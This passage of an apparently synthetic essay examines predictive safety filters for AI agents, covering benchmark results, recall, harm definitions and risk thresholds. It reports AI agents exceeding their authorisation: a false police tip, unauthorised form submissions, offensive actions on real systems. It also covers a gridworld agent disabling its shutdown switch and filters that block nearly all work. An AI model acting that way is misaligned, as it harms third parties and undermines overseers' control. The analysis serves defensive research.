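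Many of these test cases involve malicious users or planted instructions, so the proportions may differ for an agent's honest mistakes. Auto mode's misses were similar, in that its classifier often recognised the danger but wrongly inferred consent.

### When prediction makes an agent safer

The developers of predictive filters have mostly compared their own systems with rivals. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the general approach, using four fairly recent models as agents. The agents worked on simulated digital workflows, with limits on which tools, resources and information they were allowed to use, and on simulated household tasks such as cleaning a fan or pouring water.

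Each agent worked under three conditions: no prediction, an optional predictor, and a required check before each eligible action. In the third condition, the agent had to revise any blocked action, and the filter checked the revision too. The predictor normally used the same model as the agent and made SafePred-style predictions.

The required check produced these results on the digital workflows, where both scores run from 0 to 100:

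| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, required check | Completion, no prediction | Completion, required check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Safety rose for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but completion fell for three of them, most sharply for the agent whose safety improved most. When consulting the predictor was optional, safety rose for two agents and fell for two. In the household tasks, requiring the check raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0% for the Gemini agent but lowered it for the other three.

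Agents with an optional predictor rarely made good use of it. On the digital workflows, they consulted it in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. In one run, the predictor rated filing a compliance report as zero risk. The agent treated this as confirmation and filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

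Checking everything also raised the running cost, which depends on how many tokens, or units of text, the model processes. On the digital workflows, an agent with required checks used about 850,000 tokens per task, 6.3 times the roughly 135,000 used by an agent without prediction. On household tasks, the ratio was about 3.2. Much of the extra cost comes from resending the history and the rules to the model for each check, and from the agent's revisions.

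### Why accuracy can hide missed risks

Zhao and colleagues then tested seven models' predictions separately from any agent's behaviour. They gave each model a recorded run up to some point, along with the agent's next action, and asked whether a particular action would break a safety rule. The question was about that next action at horizon 1, and about the action five steps after it at horizon 6.

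They measured accuracy, the share of all answers that were correct, and recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor identified. Recall is one minus the false negative rate. With TP for risky actions flagged, FN for risky actions missed, TN for harmless actions passed, and N for all actions,

accuracy = (TP + TN) / N

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a predictor flags two of them and nothing else. Its accuracy is 92%, but its recall is 20%. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first horizon while accuracy stayed fairly stable. However, one model trained specifically to simulate agents' environments kept its recall comparatively steady, and some models recovered at later steps in the household tasks. Giving a predictor the full rules for the task could also improve recall.

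Harm is harder to foresee at longer horizons partly because the predictor has to predict what the agent will do next. A filter that checks every step can check those later actions when the agent proposes them. Weak recall five steps ahead is therefore less of a problem than it sounds if the dangerous action is still to come and can be blocked then. It is more of a problem if an early step, such as deleting the only copy of a price list, has already made harm unavoidable. The test doesn't measure how well models foresee such delayed effects, because its labels only record whether each later action breaks a rule.

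### What the altered predictions show

In their last experiment, Zhao and colleagues altered the predictions during the digital workflows to find out whether their content mattered. The results for the Qwen agent include these:

| Information from the filter | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Ordinary predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 |
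| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results of a sandbox run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent scored higher on safety when it received explanations unrelated to the risk than when it received ordinary predictions. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that safety gains don't require an agent to faithfully use valid predictions. But four of their five alterations, including this one, kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky. The filter here could therefore still block actions based on a real prediction, even though the explanation was irrelevant. The result suggests that explanations mainly help an agent find another way to finish its task, but it doesn't show that filters work equally well without foresight.

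Only the inverted predictions reversed the filter's judgement, so that it blocked the actions it would normally have allowed and let through the rest. The safety score still reached 90.1, because the filter blocked so many ordinary steps that the agent had few chances to break a rule, but the completion score fell to 13.7. With the Gemini agent, inversion produced a safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. If researchers report only safety, a filter that is wrong about nearly everything can therefore look excellent.

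In the sandbox experiment, the filter ran the agent's action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result against the available rules, instead of asking a model to predict it. This removed most of the uncertainty about the action's immediate effect. The Gemini agent's safety score was 82.4 with this method and 72.2 with ordinary predictions. The method made almost no difference for the Qwen and GLM agents, and violations still occurred later in their runs.

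The same kind of check helped far more in Wu and colleagues' tests, where the harm was immediate and visible in the sandbox copy. A sandbox can't show effects outside the copy, and it can't correct a rule check that overlooks the relevant limit. For two of Zhao and colleagues' three agents, wrong predictions of immediate effects were apparently not the main cause of the remaining violations.

In one household run, a filter identified a danger but underestimated it and allowed the action. An agent was about to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The filter blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor identified the strip as still live but rated the risk at 0.45, on the grounds that careful pouring could manage it. The threshold was 0.7, so the filter allowed the action,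 and the run failed its safety check.

### What a filter would have needed in real incidents

Benchmarks contain harms that researchers thought of in advance. Recorded incidents give some idea of what filters have to foresee outside benchmarks. The information a filter lacks can be a general fact about the world, a fact specific to one system, or the limits of what someone has authorised.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of these pages had a police tip form, and the model filled it in to say that it might have information about a case.

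To block the submission, a filter would mainly have needed the general knowledge that a tip sent through a police form reaches real investigators, who may spend time on it. It would also have needed the agent's instructions, to infer that the agent was making up an example and had no information to offer. Current language models have this general knowledge about police tips, so they could probably have foreseen the harm. A rule against submitting forms on outside websites would also have blocked the submission, without any forecast.

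Anderson also reports that an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission. The problem was that the model exceeded its authorisation. A filter that received only the page and the proposed click might have classified the action as an ordinary form submission. If the filter had also received the limit on the model's authorisation, it could have blocked the click without predicting what the government office would do with the forms.

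In the third case, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told it wasn't. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking for these tests, so the incidents don't show that a working filter failed.

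A filter would have needed the information that the environment was connected to real systems. It couldn't have inferred this from general knowledge, but ordinary software can check it. Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to leave the test environment, without having to estimate how much damage an intrusion would do. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

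A later experiment suggests that telling the agent this fact would not have been enough. Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. This supports using a separate filter, which can be useful for blocking actions even if it predicts harm no better than the agent does.

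None of these incidents required a forecast of events weeks ahead. That is encouraging for filters, but three cases are too few to show how common each kind of missing information is. Investigators can also trace a submitted form or a network connection to an agent fairly easily, while most delayed harm is harder to trace. Even the police tip was slow to come to light, and Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

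### A measurement that would settle the dispute

A decisive test would measure how often a filter predicts harm that no researcher planted. Researchers could collect actions that agents took at least three months earlier during ordinary work in many organisations. For each action, they would reconstruct the information available just before it ran and have the filter estimate the probability of harm. The owners of the affected systems, not the filter's developers, would establish what harm followed and when. The actions would have to be too recent for the model to have seen their outcomes in training.

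Each filter would judge every action three times. It would first receive only what filters receive today, such as the request and the log of earlier steps. It could then look up local facts, including backup records, scheduled jobs and legal holds. Finally, as in the JANUS experiment, it would receive a description of what happened.

If the filter caught most of the harmful actions it had missed once it could look up local facts, the main obstacle would be access to information, which companies can improve without solving alignment. If it caught them only when it was told the outcome, the critics would be right that foresight is the main obstacle. Any it still missed would be due to its standard of harm or to misunderstanding what the user had authorised.

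The researchers would need to report false negatives at a fixed false positive rate, because otherwise a filter could score well by blocking nearly everything, as the inverted filter did. They would also need separate figures for harm that appeared within minutes, within days and after weeks, because a single average could hide poor foresight of delayed harm.

If 20 in every 10,000 actions are harmful, such a study would need about 150,000 actions to include 300 harmful ones. If the filter missed 30 of those, the 95% Wilson interval for its false negative rate would run from about 7% to 14%. The interval for delayed harm alone would be wider, because only some of the 300 actions would cause delayed harm.

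## Whether harm can be defined without settling human values

Even a filter with exact information about what an action will do, as the JANUS filter had in one test, needs a standard for deciding whether the result is harmful. Critics argue that an adequate standard would have to contain most of human morality. Their opponents propose three narrower substitutes: a causal definition of harm, a measure of side effects, and a written list of prohibited outcomes.

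### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted definition in philosophy. An action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Since "without it" can mean many things, they compare the action with a default action that somebody has to choose. For an action a in circumstances x that leads to outcome y,

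harm(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

Here ā is the default action, and Y_ā is the outcome it would have produced. The sum runs over every outcome y\* that was possible under the default. P is the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened. U is a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is for the person. A filter has to decide before the agent acts, so it would average this quantity over the outcomes it predicts.

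Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments leave 80 of 100 patients alive, yet Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

The formula can explain this preference. Let survival have a utility of 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. Harm is then the probability that a patient dies who would have lived untreated. Treatment 1 has zero harm because it never makes anyone worse. Treatment 2 kills 20 of 100 patients, and half of them would have recovered on their own, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. It makes up for this by saving 40 patients who would have died, while Treatment 1 saves 30.

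Richens and colleagues get the 10% by assuming that the fatal reaction is unrelated to a patient's chances of recovering without treatment. No trial can check this directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The harm would be zero if the reaction occurred only in patients who would have died anyway, and 20% if it occurred only in patients who would have recovered. The survival figures would be the same in all three cases, so a filter using this definition needs a causal model as well as data on outcomes.

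Scoring outcomes alone does not reliably prevent harm. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, some change in the environment would make it favour needlessly harmful actions. The proof assumes only that the person cares at least a little about outcomes.

When the outcome and the default are clear, the definition can be useful. Richens and colleagues applied it to a published model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with symptom improvement as the utility and a zero dose as the default. Compared with the most effective dose, a somewhat lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

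### Harm compared with a default outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead, meaning a level of well-being that the person can reasonably expect. Write o for the actual outcome, u for its utility and d for the default. An action harms a person if

u(o) < d, and u(o) < u(o′) for some o′

where the action, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than o′. Their test of causation can hold some facts fixed while it varies the action. Suppose a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp that a rebel group was about to destroy. The refugees would have died either way, so a simple comparison finds no harm. Beckers and colleagues can hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked, and then the bombing counts as harm.

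*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) applies the same researchers' definition to the two treatments. It takes a cure as the default, since effective treatments exist. Under Treatment 1, 20 of 100 patients die of the disease, and Treatment 2 would have saved 16 of them. Under Treatment 2, 20 patients also die, and the treatment directly causes all of those deaths. The same calculation can be applied to withholding treatment, where 50 patients die and at least one of the treatments would have saved 46 of them.

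| Option | Survivors per 100 | Harm if the default is no treatment | Harm if the default is a cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 10% | 20% |

If the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm. Beckers and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. Action filters have the same problem. If the default is inaction, a filter that blocks everything never causes harm, even if the disk fills up and the server stops. LawZero's guardrail uses this default. If the default is instead a working server, blocking a necessary clean-up could count as harm.

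Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline and should change with the question. If a doctor has a duty to give Treatment 1 but gives nothing, the baseline should be Treatment 1, so the omission is harmful. A passer-by with no such duty who does nothing has only failed to help, because the baseline should then be no treatment.

They also object that the rival definition counts too much as harm. In one example, a soldier is drowning and an officer decides not to swim out. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. The rival definition can hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, and it then counts the officer's decision as harmful.

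Richens and colleagues also have to make a similar choice, because they sometimes leave out part of an action's effects. They describe two stories with identical causal models. In one, a thief takes $1 from a man, which prevents another thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. They judge that the first thief harmed the man but that the shooter did not harm the captive. To get both verdicts, they ignore the effect on the second thief but count the effect on the torturer. They can't justify this difference from the causal model, which is the same in both stories.

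Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements enter their own definition through the choice of default. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causes and utilities can be the same in both places while the default differs. They give no general method for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage, because it shows what people disagree about.

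Someone also has to choose the utility function, including whose it should be. Beckers and colleagues suggest that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, the parent's view of what is good for the child may be the right one.

Some applications have a default that is easy to accept. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that helps an expert make predictions. The default is the expert working alone, so the software does harm when the expert gets a case wrong that they would have got right alone. The user sets the limit on how often this may happen. For an agent that deletes folders, leaving the files in place is nearly as clear a default.

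### Measuring side effects instead of harm

Another approach tries to avoid judging outcomes at all. It discourages an agent from changing its environment more than its task requires. Two influential measures of this kind, from 2018 and 2019, began as penalties for reinforcement learning agents, but a filter with a suitable world model could use them to score proposed actions.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many future states an action puts out of reach. Let R(x; z) be the reachability of state z from state x, which is 1 if the agent is already there, lower the more steps it needs, and 0 if it can never get there. With s for the current state, s′ for a baseline state and N for the number of possible states, the penalty is

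relative reachability penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(0, R(s′; z) − R(s; z))

where the sum runs over all states z. In the version that worked best, the baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in gridworlds, small simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. To take the shortest route, the agent must push the box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box aside. Without a penalty, the agent took the shortest route. With the relative reachability penalty, it nearly always took the longer one, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

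The baseline has the same role as the default action in the definition of harm, and a bad choice of baseline leads to odd behaviour. In a gridworld restaurant, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. When the penalty compared each state with the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, since an eaten meal can't be restored. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, it saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

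The measure treats every state as equally valuable, so it penalises harmless changes. Suppose a computer holds two files, each either present or gone, so there are four possible states. Permanently deleting one file puts two of the four out of reach. If we ignore how many steps it takes to reach each state, the penalty is 0.5, whether the file is the firm's customer database or a scratch file nobody needs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps learned from human feedback, but those weights would be a partial account of human values.

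The measure can also miss harm that would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing for a moment, the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway, so the penalty for spilling it over the seats is zero.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals besides its task. Let Q_i(s, a) be the best total score the agent could still get on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

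penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where the sum runs over the extra goals. The agent maximises its task reward minus a scaled version of this penalty. The idea is that breaking expensive equipment interferes with many goals at once, probably including the one its designers really wanted. Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random, usually 30 of them, though as few as five were enough.

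In one gridworld, a switch was about to turn the agent off, and the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch. An agent that used attainable utility preservation and looked several steps ahead left the switch alone. An agent that used relative reachability disabled it, because staying switched on doesn't put any states out of reach. The look-ahead version of attainable utility preservation behaved as intended in all five gridworlds that Turner and colleagues tried.

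A simpler version without look-ahead missed the harm because it compared disabling the switch with waiting for a single step, after which the agent could still disable the switch. In a worked example with the switch as the only concern and the experiment's usual settings, this comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being switched off would give 250. Looking nine steps ahead solved this in the gridworld, but it would still miss harm that appears weeks later, as would a shield with a short horizon.

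Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses, so that an agent can't avoid the penalty by resisting shutdown. But this means it also penalises useful changes. Clearing space on a full disk makes many other goals easier to achieve, so it would be penalised as a side effect even though the user asked for it.

Neither measure could be applied directly to an office server. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a server has far too many states for that. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea behind attainable utility preservation to language-model agents, but its method still requires a cautious baseline action and feedback on which outcomes were bad.

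### Lists of prohibited outcomes

In practice, organisations mostly write down what their agents must not do. Claude Code's filter and SafePred both rely on such written rules. Writing a list of rules doesn't require a general theory of harm. An organisation can choose a separate default for each rule and reject comparisons that make no sense for it.

Where a benchmark's designers know what the right action would be, a list can be precise enough for software to check. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, a fixed program checks the record of the agent's actions for any that went beyond what the user had authorised, such as writing to the wrong person. Eleven leading models took unauthorised actions in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with an ambiguous request and averaged 8.4% on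 the rest. Models that finished similar shares of their tasks differed in their rates of unauthorised actions by a factor of 4.7, a difference that counting completed tasks would have missed.

These checks work because someone prepared one for every task. An organisation can't do this for requests it has not yet received, so its list must be more general, and some actions will fall outside it. Suppose a firm's list covers data loss, payments and leaks. It would not cover an agent that declines a recurring meeting for a new employee while tidying a calendar, even though the employee then misses the safety training.

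If the filter blocks only the actions on a list of harms, and declining a meeting isn't on the list, it lets the agent decline the meeting. If it blocks everything unlisted, the agent can't decline any meetings, and the list has to become a list of permitted actions. The filter can also ask the user, but the user may not know what the meeting is for.

Another option is a general clause, such as "do nothing that would seriously disadvantage an employee". This covers the missed training, but somebody has to decide what counts as a serious disadvantage. If a language model decides, the firm is relying on whatever standard of harm the model learned. The general clause therefore brings back the problem the list was supposed to avoid, but only for cases that no specific entry covers.

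How much this matters depends on how many such cases there are. For routine work, a firm can add an entry after each incident and expect fewer surprises over time, but this works less well with an agent that searches for ways around a block.

### What can be fixed in advance

An organisation can settle most of the standard for data loss beforehand. It could require that every file that existed before an action still exists afterwards or can be restored within ten minutes, unless the file's owner named it and asked for its deletion. This is close to the constraint that Weld and Etzioni wrote in 1994. Hardly anyone would dispute that files should stay as they are by default. Software with access to the backup records can check most of the rule.

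Even this rule involves value judgements. A former customer may have a legal right to have their records erased, in which case keeping the file would harm them. Someone also has to decide how bad it is to lose a file compared with delaying the agent's work. But the firm can make these decisions for its own server. The people affected only need to agree about the files, even if they disagree about morality in general.

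Unfairness is harder to define in advance. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Most people would object much more if all 1,000 belonged to one poor minority than if chance had selected them. Both policies do the same total harm, so Beckers and colleagues add a penalty when a group's average harm exceeds the population's by more than a set amount. If the minority has 5,000 members and suffers all the harm, its average harm is 0.2, compared with 0.01 for the population.

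The designer has to choose the size of the penalty and how much excess harm triggers it, and list the protected groups beforehand. Beckers and colleagues point out that the harmed group needn't be one of the usual ones. A new motorway might mainly harm one mixed, middle-class neighbourhood that nobody had thought to list. Listing every possible group wouldn't work either, because the people a policy harms always form a group themselves.

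For manipulation, even the choice of utility function is uncertain. Suppose an agent emails a firm's customers to say that most people have already renewed their contracts. A rule against false statements can block the email only if the claim is false. The agent may have chosen a true claim because it discourages customers from comparing prices, and whether that is acceptable persuasion depends on what a seller owes its customers. A causal definition could compare the email with a neutral message or with no message, and the two comparisons might give different answers.

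The email may also change what the customers want. A customer who had planned to switch suppliers may renew and feel pleased. They are worse off by the preferences they had before the email but better off by their later ones. The definitions of harm take the utility function as given, so they can't determine which preferences should count. Measures of side effects don't help unless the description of the world includes people's beliefs and wishes, and even then these measures would penalise honest advice that changes someone's mind.

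A firm can still prohibit the more concrete forms of manipulation, such as false claims, hidden charges and pretending to be someone else. These rules would prevent much of the harm people object to in manipulation, but they would not cover a message that is true, legal and designed to exploit a particular customer's loneliness.

Premise 3 of the argument against filters, that no short standard of harm covers every case, is therefore well supported for broad harms. A filter against harm in general would need answers to questions on which people still disagree. The premise is also true for narrow harms, but it matters much less there because a short standard can cover nearly all the cases that come up in ordinary work. A filter against data loss, for example, needs some agreed defaults and a few exceptions.

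### How to test a definition of harm

Researchers could test how far this division holds by having several organisations write definitions of data loss, unfairness and manipulation. Six months later, people who had not seen the definitions would judge a new set of actions by agents, with full information about what each action caused. The researchers would measure how often two people agreed with each other, and how often their judgments matched the written definitions.

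Simple percentages would be misleading because harm is rare. If two people each label 2% of actions as harmful at random, they will agree on about 96% of them. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two people agreed on 98% of the actions, kappa would be only about 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

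If a definition of harm matched people's judgements about as well as those judgements matched each other, it would provide a usable standard, fixed in advance. If people agreed with each other but not with the definition, they would share a standard that the definition didn't capture, and a model might still learn it from examples. If people disagreed even when they knew everything that had happened, neither better wording nor a better model would be enough, and someone would have to decide whose judgement the filter should follow.

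## How much risk a prohibition on harm can allow

Even where people agree on what counts as harm, a filter needs a threshold for how likely harm must be before it blocks an action. Moral philosophers have the same difficulty with absolute rules. "Never kill an innocent person" is clear when the result of an action is certain. But driving to work has a small chance of killing someone, and hardly anyone thinks driving is therefore wrong.

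### Side constraints and small risks

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the political philosopher Robert Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person, even for the sake of a greater good. He asks how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation.

A single probability cutoff for all harms would treat a 1% chance of a bruise like a 1% chance of death. Nozick therefore considers a limit on expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. The obvious limit is the smallest harm that would violate a right if it were certain. In the natural-rights tradition that Nozick discusses, stealing even a penny violates a right, so the limit could be no higher than a penny. That would forbid a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking someone's $10,000 car, and drivers routinely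 take larger risks.

Nozick suspected that any cutoff on a continuous scale of probability would look arbitrary unless some other kind of consideration justified it, and he knew of no satisfactory theory that supplied one. A society might allow trains but ban a forced game of Russian roulette that is no more dangerous to passers-by, because it values trains more. This policy is sensible, but it requires weighing benefits, which a side constraint was supposed to rule out.

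Nozick also considers allowing people to take risks if they compensate either those actually harmed or everyone put at risk. Compensating everyone would be fairer, but pricing each small risk would be enormously expensive. The legal scholar Charles Fried had suggested a cheaper arrangement, in which people let each other impose ordinary risks of death because each of them gains the freedom to act. Nozick objects that a child who dies from such a risk never gets a comparable benefit. A firm could agree to compensate clients for files its AI agent loses, but this only works for losses that money can make up for.

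### The two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) uses the problem of risk to argue against theories that treat some kinds of action as wrong whatever the consequences. In its best-known case, two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, and a sniper can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. The sniper's moral theory requires killing deliberate attackers to protect others, but absolutely forbids killing an innocent person who poses a threat without knowing it. The sniper can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

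Suppose the theory forbids shooting a skier if the chance that he is innocent is above 10%. Two skiers each have an independent 9% chance of being innocent. Under the theory, the sniper should shoot each one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so the theory also forbids shooting both.

The sniper could avoid the contradiction with a threshold of zero or 100%, but Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) explains why neither works. With a threshold of zero, an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid everything, because any action might break a promise the agent has forgotten. With a threshold of 100%, the prohibition would almost never apply, because almost nothing is completely certain.

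Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends a threshold by assessing each choice separately and not assessing combinations of choices in their own right. Jackson and Smith had anticipated a similar defense and asked what happens if the sniper can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney answers that this is still two choices, carried out with one movement. But if the sniper can only shoot both skiers or neither, there is just one choice, and its 17% risk is over the threshold. Whether the sniper may fire the same bullet therefore depends on whether separate shots were possible, which Tarsney accepts as a drawback of his view.

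A filter that checks one command at a time has the same problem. It might let an agent delete 100 folders with 100 commands but block one script that deletes them all, even though the result is the same.

Tarsney also tries to show that the threshold need not be arbitrary. He relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. In his example, someone is unsure whether they promised to help a friend paint a house, and would rather go to a ball game. If keeping a promise ranks above every other outcome and breaking one ranks below, painting dominates the game once the promise is at least 50% likely. This gives a threshold of 50% without anyone picking a number. But Tarsney concedes that this threshold looks far too lenient for serious wrongs, since it would let a judge punish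 a defendant who had a 49% chance of being innocent. He presents it as a minimum that stricter principles could add to.

### A hundred actions under a 5% limit

Small risks add up quickly for an agent that acts all day. Suppose a filter blocks any action with more than a 5% risk of harm, and an agent takes 100 actions with a 4% risk each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is

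1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The filter has applied its rule correctly every time, and harm is almost certain. To hold the total risk to 5%, each action could have a risk r of only

r = 1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.05%

For 10,000 actions, the limit would be about 0.0005% each. No filter described so far can estimate risks that precisely in an open environment.

Instead of dividing the total equally, the filter could keep a running account. After allowing a deletion with a 4% risk, it could allow a second action only if the risk were about 1% or less. It would then block an identical deletion only because the first had used up most of the allowance. Huemer finds the same oddity in criminal trials. If each juror had a lifetime limit on the risk of punishing innocent people, a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need stronger evidence in the next case than the other jurors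 would.

Someone also has to decide what the total covers. If ten agents at a firm each have a separate 5% allowance, the chance that at least one of them causes harm is about 40%. If they share one allowance, a careless agent can use it up and stop the other nine from working. A total that covers enough decisions will exceed almost any limit, even if each one carries little risk. For example, a court system that convicted a million people, each with a 0.01% chance of being innocent, would punish 100 innocent people on average.

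The total chance of any harm can also be a misleading measure. Suppose all 100 deletions depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a single legal hold covers every folder. The chance of at least one harmful deletion is then only 4%, compared with 98% for independent risks, but if the hold exists, all 100 deletions are harmful. The expected number of harmful deletions is four in both cases. A limit on the chance of any harm would allow the deletions with a shared risk and block those with independent risks.

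Limiting the risk to each person doesn't solve the problem either. Huemer imagines a soldier choosing how to end a war under a rule that no individual may face more than a 10% risk of wrongful death. The rule forbids shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. But it allows the soldier to destroy one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, and kill a million civilians, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. Similarly, if a filter allowed up to a 5% risk to each client, an agent could wipe the files of one client chosen at random from 25, since each would face a 4% risk.

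Huemer proposes giving up absolute prohibitions. If a harm that is sure to happen counts against an action with a finite weight W, a harm with probability p counts against it with weight p × W, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. The threshold rule for filters works in much the same way, by comparing expected losses. If two independent actions are each worth the risk, taking both is also worth the risk, so the contradiction about the skiers disappears.

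But the filter no longer enforces a prohibition. With a threshold of 0.2%, 100 deletions just below it have about an 18% chance of destroying at least one folder. The filter allows them because blocking them all would, on average, waste more of the user's time than the lost folders would. That is reasonable for folders, but few people would accept the same reasoning about deaths. A designer can make W very large for deaths, but the rule then comes close to a ban again and blocks many actions with tiny risks. The cautious rules for a Bayesian oracle don't help with this choice, because they bound an action's risk but don't determine how much risk is acceptable.

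### The paralysis argument

These examples assume that the filter can at least list the harms an action might cause. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, consider harms that nobody could list. Their argument is aimed at non-consequentialists, who hold that the rightness of an action doesn't depend only on how good its results are. It has eight main premises:

1. Almost any ordinary action may change which people will exist.
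2. Those people will go on to cause many harms and prevent many others, and nobody can foresee which.
3. Doing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm to happen.
4. The reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for giving them equal benefits.
5. The reasons for giving a benefit are not much stronger, if at all, than the reasons for letting it happen.
6. Nobody has more reason to expect unforeseeable harm from acting than from staying still, and the same is true of unforeseeable benefit.
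7. Someone who stays still merely allows the harms that follow.
8. The unforeseeable effects of an action matter more, in total, than the foreseeable ones.

The first two premises depend on facts about biology and traffic. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. That child may grow up to drive. American motorists have three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so roughly one motorist in 100 will be in a fatal accident. Some people will therefore die because of the trip, and others will live because a dangerous driver was never born.

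The premises about harm and benefit rest on familiar cases. Most people think it would be wrong to run over one person on a narrow path to reach five others who are drowning. The claim that doing harm is worse than allowing it doesn't fully explain this judgement, because driving on also actively saves five people. MacAskill and Mogensen therefore add that harming counts for more than benefiting. For the fifth premise, they imagine someone who can use a vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. Clearly, that person should let the five be saved, so giving a benefit personally can't count for much more than letting it happen.

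The conclusion follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an unforeseeable harm has the same probability q whether a person drives or stays at home. Let D be the moral weight of doing that harm and A the smaller weight of allowing it. If benefits are equally likely and count equally in both cases, they cancel out. With n possible harms of this kind, the reason against driving is

n × q × (D − A)

The future may be very long, so n may be enormous, while the value of the groceries stays the same. People should therefore do as little as possible.

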